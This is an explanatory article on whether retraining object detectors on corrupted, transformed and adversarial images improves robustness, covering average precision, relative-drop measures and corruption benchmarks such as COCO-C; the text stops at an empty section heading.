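# Does retraining on mutated, corrupted and adversarial images make object detectors more robust?

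## Object detectors, average precision and three kinds of altered image

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and naming them. Unlike an image classifier, which only has to label a picture as containing a dog, a detector must also mark where the dog is, usually with a rectangle, and do the same for every other dog, car or person in view. Autonomous vehicles, surveillance cameras, medical imaging and factory inspection all use detectors. A detector that does well on ordinary photographs can do much worse when it snows, when the picture is out of focus, or when somebody has tampered with the image. A common remedy is to add altered images to the training set and retrain the detector. To judge whether this works, we need a way to score detectors and a clear understanding of how the images were altered.

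### What a detector outputs

Each detection consists of a class, a bounding box and a confidence score between 0 and 1, as Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*. Four numbers define the box, for instance the coordinates of two opposite corners. The output for a street scene might list a car in one box with confidence 0.93 and a person in another with confidence 0.71.

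Most current detectors are neural networks with the same broad layout. First, the backbone, a stack of layers, turns the image's pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers describing the patterns in each region. Developers often start from a backbone already trained on other images. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, took theirs from DINOv2, a general vision model, and found that this markedly raised accuracy on small datasets. In many designs, a neck then combines feature maps of different resolutions, which helps with objects of different sizes. Finally, the detection head converts the features into boxes and class scores. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family, do this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box.

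The head usually produces far too many boxes. In YOLO26 (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026), the dense version of the head produces 8,400 candidates per image, many of them around the same object. Most detectors built on convolutional networks remove these duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). In its usual greedy form, described in *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019), NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

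That fixed amount is a compromise. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) points out that wide suppression removes false detections, but in a crowd it can also remove the correct box for a neighbouring person. In the crowd photographs that Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) collected for *CrowdHuman*, an average image contains 2.4 pairs of people whose boxes overlap by more than 0.5. At that setting, NMS would remove some of these boxes even if the detector drew every box perfectly. Some newer detectors don't use NMS. DETR-type detectors, which use transformers, learn to give one box per object, and so does YOLO26's default head, which returns at most 300 boxes per image.

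### From overlapping boxes to mean average precision

Scoring starts from test images on which people have already drawn the correct boxes, the ground truth. The first thing to measure is how well a predicted box fits a true one:

overlap (IoU) = area that both boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

IoU stands for intersection over union. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The scale is stricter than it looks, because a box of exactly the right size has an IoU of only 0.5 when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A shift of a seventh gives an IoU of 0.75, and a shift of about a fortieth gives 0.95.

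Given a threshold, say 0.5, a true positive is a box of the right class that reaches the threshold with an object no other box has claimed. Every other box is a false positive, including a second box on an object that the detector has already found. An object without a matching box is a false negative. There are no true negatives to count, because, as Padilla, Netto and da Silva note in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, any image has infinitely many boxes that a detector should not draw. Plain accuracy is therefore useless here, and evaluators use two other ratios:

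precision = true positives ÷ all boxes the detector returned

recall = true positives ÷ all objects in the ground truth

Precision and recall both depend on the minimum confidence score a box needs to count. A high cut-off leaves few boxes, most of them right, and misses many objects. Lowering it finds more objects but usually lets in more mistakes. Average precision (AP) covers the whole range of cut-offs. It is calculated by ranking the boxes by confidence, adding them one at a time, and recording precision and recall after each.

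Suppose a test set consists of one photograph with four people in it, and the detector returns five boxes labelled "person".

| Confidence | What the box surrounds | IoU | Correct at 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | first person | 0.92 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | upper body of the first person | 0.40 | no | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | second person | 0.62 | yes | 2/3 | 2/4 |
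| 0.60 | a lamp post | 0 | no | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.50 | third person | 0.87 | yes | 3/5 | 3/4 |

The fourth person has no box at all. Precision zigzags on the way down the table, falling to 1/2 and climbing back to 2/3. To smooth this out, evaluators give each level of recall the best precision reached at that level or any higher one. AP is then the area under the smoothed curve. The first quarter of recall has precision 1, the second 0.667, the third 0.6, and the last quarter, which the detector never reaches, counts as 0:

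AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.567, or 56.7 on the scale from 0 to 100

Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted mean of the average precision for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

AP uses the confidence scores only to rank the boxes, so mAP can miss some effects of altering an image. If fog halved every confidence in the table, AP would stay at 56.7, although a system that discards boxes below 0.5 would now report no people. Extra false boxes matter only if they rank high. A hundred of them with confidence 0.10 would leave AP unchanged here, while a hundred with confidence 0.97 would lower it to about 2. A fall in mAP also doesn't show by itself whether the detector missed objects, misplaced them or misclassified them. For this reason, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) add separate measures of localisation and classification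 errors in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*.

### AP50 and COCO-style AP

The 56.7 above is an AP50, because a box counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. The benchmark for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, uses a stricter score. It averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

In the example, all three good boxes pass at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, which gives 56.7 each time. From 0.65 to 0.85 the second person's box fails and AP is 35.0. At 0.90 only the first box survives, for an AP of 25.0, and at 0.95 nothing does. The average is 37.0, almost twenty points lower for exactly the same boxes. (COCO's own procedure, which *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) sets out, reads the curve at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall instead of measuring the area. That would turn the 56.7 into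 57.1.)

The gap is about as large in practice. The biggest RF-DETR model that Robinson and colleagues compare with other detectors on COCO has a COCO-style AP of 60.1 and an AP50 of 78.5. Papers often write "mAP" for either score, so a reader can mistake a switch between the two for a change in the detector.

The same damage can also change the two scores differently. Suppose blur leaves every confidence in the example unchanged but makes the third person's box less accurate, so that its IoU drops from 0.87 to 0.66. AP50 stays the same, but COCO-style AP falls from 37.0 to 33.0. A study that reports only AP50 will not show this kind of harm or whether retraining repairs it.

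### Three ways to alter an image

Natural transformations are mild changes that keep the meaning of the picture. If you darken a photograph of a busy shopping street a little, mirror it and shift it by one pixel, the people are all still there and easy to find. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) apply such changes to crowd photographs in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* They draw random settings for brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, flip the image, move it by up to two pixels and rescale it to between half and full size. An automatic check rejects images that have changed too much to keep their meaning. When a flip or a shift moves the people, the ground-truth boxes have to move with them.

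A corruption lowers the quality of an image without moving the objects in it. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) opens with a picture of a dragon. Faster R-CNN detects the dragon in the clean version but labels it a bird. When simulated snow is added, the detector misses the dragon, though a person can still see it easily. The benchmark has 15 such corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression), each at five severities. The difference between corruptions and natural transformations is a matter of degree. For example, the sharpness setting that Pavlitskaya and colleagues use blurs the image at its lowest value.

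An adversarial example comes from a search. In ordinary training, an algorithm measures the detector's error with a loss function and adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to make the loss larger. In the notation of Winter and colleagues, with x for the image, y for its correct labels, θ for the parameters and δ for the change to the image, the attacker looks for

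max L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

The budget ε keeps the change small by limiting how far each pixel's value can move. With ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, a pixel of value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some attacks drop this limit and instead put a conspicuous patch on one part of the scene.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues use an attack called Daedalus. In a picture of the same shopping street, it would shrink the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap. NMS would then have no duplicates to delete, so the output would fill with false detections, even though the picture might look much the same to a person.

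Mirroring a photograph or adding snow to it requires no knowledge of the detector, so the same altered photograph can test any number of detectors, before or after retraining. These tests measure how a detector copes with a typical bad image. An adversarial example, by contrast, depends on θ, the parameters of one particular model, and approximates the worst image an opponent can find within the budget. Retraining changes θ, so an image that defeated the old model may be harmless to the new one, while a fresh search may find another that defeats it.

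Selection makes this distinction slightly less sharp. Pavlitskaya and colleagues generate their natural transformations at random but keep for retraining only the images on which the detector does badly, so the images they keep depend on the model. Still, picking failures out of a few thousand random draws is a much weaker search than adjusting each pixel to increase the loss.

### The test sets

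Five collections of labelled images recur in this research.

- PASCAL VOC is the oldest and simplest, with 20 classes and about 11,000 images; by convention its score is AP50.
- COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Microsoft COCO*, has 328,000 images of cluttered everyday scenes with 7.7 labelled objects each, against 2.3 in PASCAL VOC; its detection contest uses 80 classes.
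- Cityscapes consists of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German, 5,000 of them with fine labels. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow, so a snowstorm in a Cityscapes test is a simulated one.
- CrowdHuman has a single target, people, at an average of 22.6 per image, with 15,000 images for training, 4,370 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Shao and colleagues keep the labels of the last group private.
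- BDD100K, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), contains 100,000 driving videos from varied places and weather, which lets researchers train on clear days and test on real rain, snow and darkness.

Scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. Michaelis and colleagues report 80.5 for a Faster R-CNN on clean PASCAL VOC images and 36.3 for the same design on clean COCO images. COCO has harder images, more classes and stricter scoring.

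### The question

Researchers have retrained detectors on all three kinds of altered image, and the gains they report can be large. Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained YOLOv3, an older member of the YOLO family, and report average relative improvements in mAP of between 26.21% and 64.24%, depending on the kind of alteration. Such an improvement could mean that the detector became better at finding people in any image, including clean ones, or that it learned to cope only with the particular blur or noise in its new training images. If the test reused adversarial images made against the old model, the retrained detector may be no safer from an attacker who makes new ones against it. The question is therefore whether retraining helps against the same alteration, a different one of the same kind, or a new attack on the retrained detector.

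## Calculating a relative drop in mAP and reading it correctly

In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 mAP on clean COCO images and an average of 18.2 on corrupted copies of them. That is an absolute drop of about 18 points, or a relative drop of about half. Two detectors can rank differently depending on which drop you compare, and papers on retraining often report another percentage that is easy to mistake for either.

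### The formulas

The 18.2 is an average of 75 scores, one for each of 15 corruption types at each of five severities. If P(c, s) is the score under corruption c at severity s, the mean performance under corruption is

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

Three further measures compare this average with the score on clean images:

rPC = mPC ÷ clean mAP

relative drop = (clean mAP − mPC) ÷ clean mAP = 1 − rPC

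point gap = clean mAP − mPC

Someone choosing a detector for bad images should look at mPC first, because it is the score the detector actually reaches on them. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by it. But a high mPC may only mean that the detector is good at everything. The relative performance under corruption, rPC, is the share of the clean score that survives, and the relative drop is the share that is lost. The point gap is the same loss in mAP points. For this Faster R-CNN, rPC is 50.2%, the relative drop 49.8% and the point gap 18.1. (Dividing the rounded scores gives an rPC of 50.1%. Differences of 0.1 like this one recur below.)

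The same formula measures the effect of a single alteration, such as one attack or one level of fog, when the score for that alteration replaces mPC. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, use "relative robustness" for the share of the score that remains, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, calculate a relative drop in recall instead of mAP.

Rearranging the definition of rPC gives mPC = clean mAP × rPC. If mPC rises after retraining, the detector has become more accurate on clean images, or it keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, or both. A paper that reports only the rise in mPC doesn't show which of these happened.

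### Share lost, percentage change and points

Retraining brings in a second comparison, between the old detector and the new one. In one experiment, Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the Cityscapes training images repainted with the textures of paintings. The clean score of Faster R-CNN hardly moved, from 36.4 to 36.3, while mPC rose from 12.2 to 17.2. There are at least three ways to report this:

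- mPC rose by 5.0 points.
- mPC rose by 41%, because 5.0 is 41% of the old score of 12.2.
- The relative drop shrank from 66.6% to 52.6%.

The paper's discussion uses the 41% figure. Retraining narrowed the gap from 24.2 to 19.1 points, a reduction of about a fifth, so 41% is not the share of the damage that retraining repaired.

A percentage change also depends heavily on how low the old score was. On PASCAL VOC the same method raised mPC by 7.6 points, from 48.6 to 56.2, which is a larger gain in points than on Cityscapes but an improvement of only 16%. A detector that went from 2 to 4 would improve by 100% and still be useless. The relative improvements that Pavlitskaya and colleagues report for person detection are percentage changes of this kind, so they are not comparable to a relative drop.

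### Why a ratio needs both its terms

The table compares four versions of an R-CNN detector on COCO, all from Michaelis and colleagues.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mPC | Point gap | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, small backbone (ResNet-50) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, large backbone (ResNeXt-101-64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, small backbone (ResNet-50) | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
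| Faster R-CNN, small backbone, trained only on stylized images | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 65.6% |

Going by rPC, the large backbone makes Faster R-CNN clearly more robust. Going by the point gap, it makes almost no difference. Two backbones of intermediate size have gaps of 17.6 and 17.8, and the paper describes the loss as a fixed penalty that does not depend on the clean score, except under blur. If the gap is fixed, rPC must rise with clean accuracy:

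rPC = 1 − point gap ÷ clean mAP

With a gap of exactly 18 points, the formula gives 50.4% for the small backbone and 56.4% for the large one, very close to the reported values. So you would expect the higher rPC from a detector that scores five points better on both clean and corrupted images.

The large backbone is still more robust than a detector with nearly the same clean accuracy. Cascade Mask R-CNN keeps the small backbone and gets its extra accuracy from a more elaborate detection head. It scores 41.2 on clean images, compared with 41.3 for the large backbone, but its mPC is 2.7 points lower. Relative to the plain Faster R-CNN, the better head added 4.9 points on clean images and only 2.5 on corrupted ones, while the larger backbone added 5.0 and 5.2. The larger backbone's gain carries over fully to corrupted images, which is a real benefit, though a smaller one than the rise in rPC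 from 50% to 57% suggests.

The last row of the table shows more clearly how these measures can mislead. The researchers replaced every COCO training image with a stylized version, so the detector never saw an ordinary photograph during training. It did worse than the original detector on both clean and corrupted images, with mPC falling from 18.2 to 14.1. But its rPC rose from 50.2% to 65.6% and its point gap shrank from 18.1 to 7.4, so both measures make it look far more robust. The ratio rose because the clean score fell by 41% and mPC by only 23%. A detector that scored only 1 out of 100 on both clean and corrupted images would have an rPC of 100% and no gap at all.

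The same problem appears in another study. Pathak and colleagues measured how well detectors that find objects from a text description do on COCO when the images are pixelated. They write that relative robustness is "independent of absolute performance" and so allows comparisons between models and datasets. But they also find that it rises roughly in line with accuracy, though their results include a clear exception. A version of the FIBER-B detector fine-tuned on COCO fell from 58.4 to 36.6 and kept 63% of its score. Another version, fine-tuned on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that refer to particular objects, fell from 15.5 to 10.9 and kept 70%. The COCO version is still the better choice for pixelated images, because its score on them is more than three times as high.

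Relative drops are more informative when the detectors' clean scores are close. In the same tests, a version of GLIP fell from 44.9 to 22.3 mAP, and a version of YOLO-World fell from 45.4 to 10.1. They started nearly equal, and GLIP ranks as more robust whether we compare absolute drops, relative drops or final scores.

A ratio also isolates the effect of the alteration only if the clean and altered images show the same scenes. Photographs of real bad weather usually show different ones. When Michaelis and colleagues tested on BDD100K, a detector trained on ordinary and stylized images scored 27.7 on clear-weather photographs and 28.0 on those labelled rainy, an rPC of 101.1%. Rain is unlikely to have improved detection, but the rainy photographs show different streets, and many show only wet roads, not falling rain.

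An rPC or a relative drop should therefore always appear with the clean and altered scores, so that readers can calculate all the other measures. From the ratio alone, a more robust detector can look the same as one that has only become worse on clean images.

### What the average over corruptions hides

The formula for mPC weights all 75 scores equally, so a detector that does moderately well on every corruption can have the same mPC as one that does very well in fog and fails completely in snow.

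The drop can differ greatly between corruptions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors on drone images of people in need of rescue. On one of their two datasets, simulated rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11% in relative terms, while the strongest level of low light reduced it to zero. An average of the drops for rain and low light would not describe either condition accurately.

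Averaging over severities raises a different problem, because the severity levels 1 to 5 have no common unit. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each corruption changes COCO images. One of its measures is LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. It is 0 for identical images and grows with the difference. At severity 3, Gaussian noise has an LPIPS of 0.513 and pixelation 0.227, so the same severity level is a much larger visible change for Gaussian noise than for pixelation.

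The severity levels don't always rise in order, either. For elastic transform, which warps the image as if it were printed on rubber, Becker and colleagues measured 0.424, 0.511, 0.207, 0.332 and 0.404 at severities 1 to 5. The strongest distortion is at level 2. The benchmark also warps the image without moving the ground-truth boxes, so a detector that correctly locates a displaced object can lose points. Elastic transform supplies 5 of the 75 scores in mPC.

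The same name can also refer to different corruptions in different programs. Becker and colleagues compare a benchmark with a set of distortions from image-quality research. Gaussian blur at severity 1 has an LPIPS of 0.171 in the benchmark but leaves the picture unchanged in the image-quality set. Averages from the two would not be comparable even if both were labelled "Gaussian blur, severities 1 to 5".

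The same paper proposes sorting corruptions by where they arise (the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing or the transmission) as well as by how they look. The word "causal" in its title refers only to this sorting by origin. The distinction matters for blur, which can come from poor focus, movement or smoothing by the camera's software. A detector that handles one of these may fail on another, and a single score for "blur" would not show the difference.

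Adjusting every corruption to the same measured strength probably wouldn't fix the average, because the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it harms a detector. On PASCAL VOC, Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors tended to keep slightly more of their score under corruptions that changed the pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local detail intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels and does great damage. Vinaykumar and Kamasani similarly found that smoke and dust at the highest severity reduce contrast almost equally, yet YOLOv11 had a recall of 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. Becker and colleagues accordingly offer their measurements as a description of the images, not a prediction of difficulty. It is safer to publish the scores for each corruption and severity next to the average.

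### Why AP50 and COCO-style AP fall by different amounts

Because COCO-style AP also rewards close-fitting boxes, damage that makes boxes less accurate and damage that makes them disappear affect it and AP50 differently.

In the earlier example of four people in one photograph, blur made the third person's box less accurate, which lowered COCO-style AP but not AP50. Suppose fog instead makes the detector miss the second person, whose box was already a loose fit, with an overlap of 0.62. That box counted at only three of the ten COCO thresholds, so losing it lowers COCO-style AP much less than AP50.

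| Damage | AP50 | Relative drop | COCO-style AP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.7 | – | 37.0 | – |
| third person's box becomes less accurate | 56.7 | 0% | 33.0 | 10.8% |
| second person's box disappears | 37.5 | 33.8% | 32.5 | 12.2% |

Neither score is consistently more sensitive, and no general factor converts a drop in one into a drop in the other. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) avoids this problem by plotting both against rising severity for four detectors.

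The difference between AP50 and COCO-style AP also affects comparisons between datasets. For the same Faster R-CNN design, Michaelis and colleagues report an rPC of 60.4% on PASCAL VOC, 50.2% on COCO and 33.4% on Cityscapes. They point out that PASCAL VOC has rather simple images and Cityscapes has many small objects. But the PASCAL VOC figure uses AP50 and the other two use COCO-style AP, so part of the ten-point gap between PASCAL VOC and COCO may come from the scoring. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between COCO and Cityscapes.

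### Separate scores for finding and naming objects

Winter and colleagues use two scores alongside mAP, both at an overlap threshold of 0.5. These scores help distinguish a car that the detector misses from one that it labels as a boat.

APloc = average precision after merging all classes into one

CSR = objects found and correctly named ÷ all objects in the ground truth

APloc counts a well-placed box around an object as correct, whatever its label. The score falls when the detector misses objects or adds confident false boxes. To calculate the classification success ratio (CSR), the evaluator takes the most confident box that sufficiently overlaps each true object and checks whether its class is right.

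APloc and CSR are useful together for an attack called EBAD, which aims to make detectors mislabel objects. Against YOLOv3, one version lowered mAP from 75.8 to 19.3, a relative drop of 74.5%. APloc fell only from 79.6 to 64.1 (19.5%), while CSR fell from 85.8 to 42.0 (51.0%). The detector still found most of the objects but often mislabeled them, which mAP alone could not show.

CSR, however, also depends on localisation. Winter and colleagues describe it as a measure of classification apart from localisation failures, but they also note that it equals recall over all classes together, which falls whenever the detector misses an object. If an image contains ten objects, a detector that finds eight and names six correctly has a CSR of 60%, and so does one that finds only six and names them all correctly. False boxes in empty parts of the image leave CSR unchanged. A large drop in CSR with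 a small drop in APloc is therefore good evidence that the detector is misnaming objects. When both fall sharply, as they do under an attack called OSFD (APloc to 5.2 and CSR to 25.6 on YOLOv3), the two scores are not enough to tell how many objects the detector missed and how many it misnamed.

Other papers separate the errors differently. Vinaykumar and Kamasani measure how far the box moves for people whom the detector finds in both the clean and the altered image, so missed people don't affect the figure. They found that these boxes mostly stayed in place, so the main failure was missed people. *Fluently Lying* (2026) subtracts the percentage of boxes that disappear under attack from the relative drop in mAP. A result near zero means that the number of boxes and mAP fall by about the same percentage. A high result with few lost boxes means that the detector still reports objects but is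 wrong about them.

### Other meanings of "relative"

A score called "relative" is not always divided by the detector's own clean score. *MSC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for driving systems with several sensors, divides by the model's own clean score to get its "Resilience Score", but its "Relative Resilience Score" compares one model with a baseline model. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), which deals with sensor data, takes the abbreviation rPC from Michaelis and colleagues but applies it to errors instead of accuracy, so a lower rPC is better there.

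The most confusing case for object detection is in the documentation of NRTK, a software toolkit that alters test images. An earlier edition of NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations* calculates what it calls "relative mAP". It runs a YOLO11 detector on an unaltered aerial photograph and gets 23 boxes: 15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and a motorcycle. It then shifts, rotates or crops the photograph, runs the detector again, and scores the new boxes against the original 23, which it treats as the ground truth.

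NRTK's score measures how much the detector's output changes, which is useful when the images have no labels. But it is not 1 minus the relative drop, and the two can even move in opposite directions. In the example with four people, two of the detector's five boxes were wrong. Suppose a slight darkening removes these two and leaves the other three unchanged. AP50, measured against the people actually in the picture, would rise from 56.7 to 75.0, but NRTK's score would fall from 1.0 to about 0.6 because its method counts the two missing boxes as missed objects.

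A later edition of NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations* keeps the calculation but drops the word "relative" and refers to "absolute mAP". The score on the unaltered image is still 1.0 by construction, no matter how many objects the detector missed in that image.

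## How far detectors fall under natural transformations and corruptions

Most of what researchers know about detectors that haven't been retrained on altered images comes from simulated corruptions, because a program can add fog or noise to any labelled image and keep the labels. On COCO, older detectors lose about half of their score under these corruptions. Newer ones lose about as many points but keep a larger share because they start with higher scores, and a single corruption can still take away most of the score. There is much less evidence on mild changes, such as a small shift, and on real bad weather.

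### How the corruption benchmarks are made

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues made three benchmarks, PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, by corrupting existing test images. They took their 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a test that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had designed for image classifiers:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in dim light) and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values).
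- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transform, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The original code worked only for fixed image sizes, and many of the corruptions needed square images. Michaelis and colleagues rewrote it to accept images of any size, as well as greyscale images. For example, the code simulates frost by laying part of a frost photograph over the image, and it now enlarges the photograph when the image is bigger.

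The program applies each corruption to every test image at all five severities. COCO-C has 375,000 corrupted images, made from the 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set. Cityscapes-C has 37,500, made from 500 street scenes, and PASCAL-C uses the 2007 test set of about 5,000 images.

Michaelis and colleagues want the benchmarks to measure how well a detector handles corruptions it wasn't trained on, so they ask developers not to train on any of the 15 test corruptions. They supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for checking a model during development. A detector retrained on the test corruptions can score much higher without handling unfamiliar ones any better.

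Later studies often run only part of this grid, so their averages do not always cover the same conditions. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a large comparison of models, uses only severity 3. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* applies one corruption to each image at all five severities, which needs 25,000 images instead of 375,000.

### From Faster R-CNN to current detectors

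In a 2019 study, Faster R-CNN kept about 60% of its clean score on PASCAL-C, 50% on COCO-C and 33% on Cityscapes-C. These results now serve mainly as a baseline. The best detector in that study, Hybrid Task Cascade (HTC), kept 65% on COCO-C. It combined a stronger backbone, a better detection head and additional training data, so its result doesn't show how much each helped.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a training method for robustness and reports how several detectors perform without it. The table lists those detectors below four from 2019.

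| Detector | Source | Clean mAP | mAP on COCO-C | Point gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Michaelis and colleagues | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 49.9% |
| Faster R-CNN with deformable convolutions | Michaelis and colleagues | 40.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 43.9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | Michaelis and colleagues | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50.3% |
| HTC | Michaelis and colleagues | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 35.3% |
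| RetinaNet | *Suppress and Diversify* | 36.3 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 52.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | *Suppress and Diversify* | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 53.5% |
| YOLOv5s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 39.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50.0% |
| YOLOv8s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 44.7% |

RetinaNet appears twice with slightly different scores, so it is safer to compare detectors within one study. In the newer results, YOLOv8s beats Faster R-CNN by 8.5 points on clean images and by 8.0 on corrupted ones, which makes it the better choice for bad images. But corruption lowers its score by 20.6 points, about as much as it lowers Faster R-CNN's, so its relative drop is smaller only because its clean score is higher.

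*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* found a similar pattern in other recent detectors. The medium-sized versions of YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11, along with the transformer-based RT-DETR, all lost accuracy steadily as corruption severity rose.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* makes the broadest comparison, covering 61 detectors. Those with higher clean scores generally did better on corrupted images too, and those with transformer backbones did best. Only one convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-B, came close. A transformer in the detection head seems to matter much less. DINO and DDQ-DETR, which both have one, were among the better detectors with a large Swin transformer as their backbone, but did very poorly on corrupted images with the small convolutional ResNet-50. This agrees with the 2019 finding that a better backbone helps more on corrupted images than a better head. However,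 large backbones are often pretrained on more data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the extra data.

The same study also rates each detector by its lowest mAP across 23 corruptions at severity 3, including eight added "3D" corruptions that use estimated scene depth. Every detector did badly on this measure because the detectors failed almost completely on 3D fog and two kinds of 3D motion blur. Their scores on most corruptions were reasonable, though well below those on clean images.

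### Which corruptions do the most damage

*VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports separate results for the text-based detector YOLO-World on each of the 15 corruptions in PASCAL-C. The paper presents a way to adapt such detectors to the images they process in use, but the scores below are without adaptation.

The last column shows how much each corruption changes the pixels, given as an approximate root-mean-square change on the 0–255 brightness scale. These values are converted from decibel measurements that Becker and colleagues made on COCO images at severity 3.

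| Corruption | YOLO-World, AP50 | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 73.6 | 58 |
| Fog | 70.4 | 62 |
| Frost | 50.6 | 83 |
| Snow | 46.4 | 70 |
| Elastic transform | 42.0 | 30 |
| Contrast | 41.3 | 48 |
| Defocus blur | 32.4 | 20 |
| Zoom blur | 30.1 | 33 |
| Motion blur | 26.9 | 25 |
| JPEG compression | 26.1 | 12 |
| Shot noise | 17.2 | 42 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.9 | 41 |
| Impulse noise | 16.2 | 44 |
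| Glass blur | 11.3 | 23 |
| Pixelation | 8.9 | 15 |

The scores average 34.0, but few are close to that. If YOLO-World's clean score is at least 73.6, its score on brightened images, then pixelation lowers it by at least 88%. The four weather corruptions do the least harm as a group, and noise does the most.

Grounding DINO, another detector that works from text, also did best on the weather group, scoring 34.7 mAP on COCO-C, compared with 23.0 on the digital corruptions and only 11.2 on blur. The name "weather" is slightly misleading, since the group includes brightness, the easiest corruption in the table.

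The exact ranking of corruptions by how much they lower a detector's score varies between detectors, so one detector's ranking is only a rough guide to another's. In the pixelation tests by Pathak and colleagues, for instance, YOLO-World lost far more of its score than GLIP.

The effect of severity also varies between corruptions, partly because the steps differ in size. Becker and colleagues found that going from severity 1 to 5 raises the pixel change from about 20 to 75 for Gaussian noise, but only from 10 to 15 for JPEG compression. A detector whose score barely falls across the JPEG levels has therefore faced a much smaller increase in distortion than one whose score holds up across the noise levels. Becker and colleagues also warn that a detector can look stable over all five levels and then fail sharply just beyond them.

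### Why the size of the pixel change predicts so little

Scores in the table tend to rise with the pixel changes in the last column, with a correlation of about 0.66, whereas they would fall if larger changes did more harm. The comparison is rough because the scores and pixel changes come from different images, but Michaelis and colleagues measured both on PASCAL-C and found a weaker correlation in the same direction.

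To see how this can happen, suppose a row of 20 pixels has ten from a dark car, each with the value 60, followed by ten from a pale wall, each with the value 180. The car's outline is the step of 120 between them.

Fog that mixes each pixel half and half with a light grey of 200 changes the car's pixels to 130 and the wall's to 190. All 20 pixels change, by a root-mean-square amount of 50, but the brightness still has a single step, in the same place and half as high.

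Impulse noise might instead turn one pixel of the car white, from 60 to 255. The root-mean-square change is smaller, about 44, and 19 of the 20 pixels are unchanged. But the row now has two false steps of 195, both larger than the real step.

Detectors rely on local patterns such as edges and textures, which the first layers of the backbone extract. Fog weakens these patterns evenly, while noise adds new ones across the image. Pixelation and blur remove fine detail, which can erase a small object even though the average brightness of each area hardly changes.

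Pixelation and fog show this contrast more clearly than the usual example, impulse noise and fog. Pixelation at its strongest changes the pixels by about 17, while even the lightest fog changes them by about 51. The contrast between impulse noise and fog doesn't hold at every severity, because at level 5 impulse noise changes the pixels more than fog does.

Michaelis and colleagues also tried SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in local structure, but it predicted the detector's performance only a little better than comparing single pixels did. Faster R-CNN tended to keep more of its score when the corrupted image was more similar to the original, but the correlation was only 0.48. Neither measure predicts performance well enough to replace running the detector.

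### Shifts, rotations, crops and brightness

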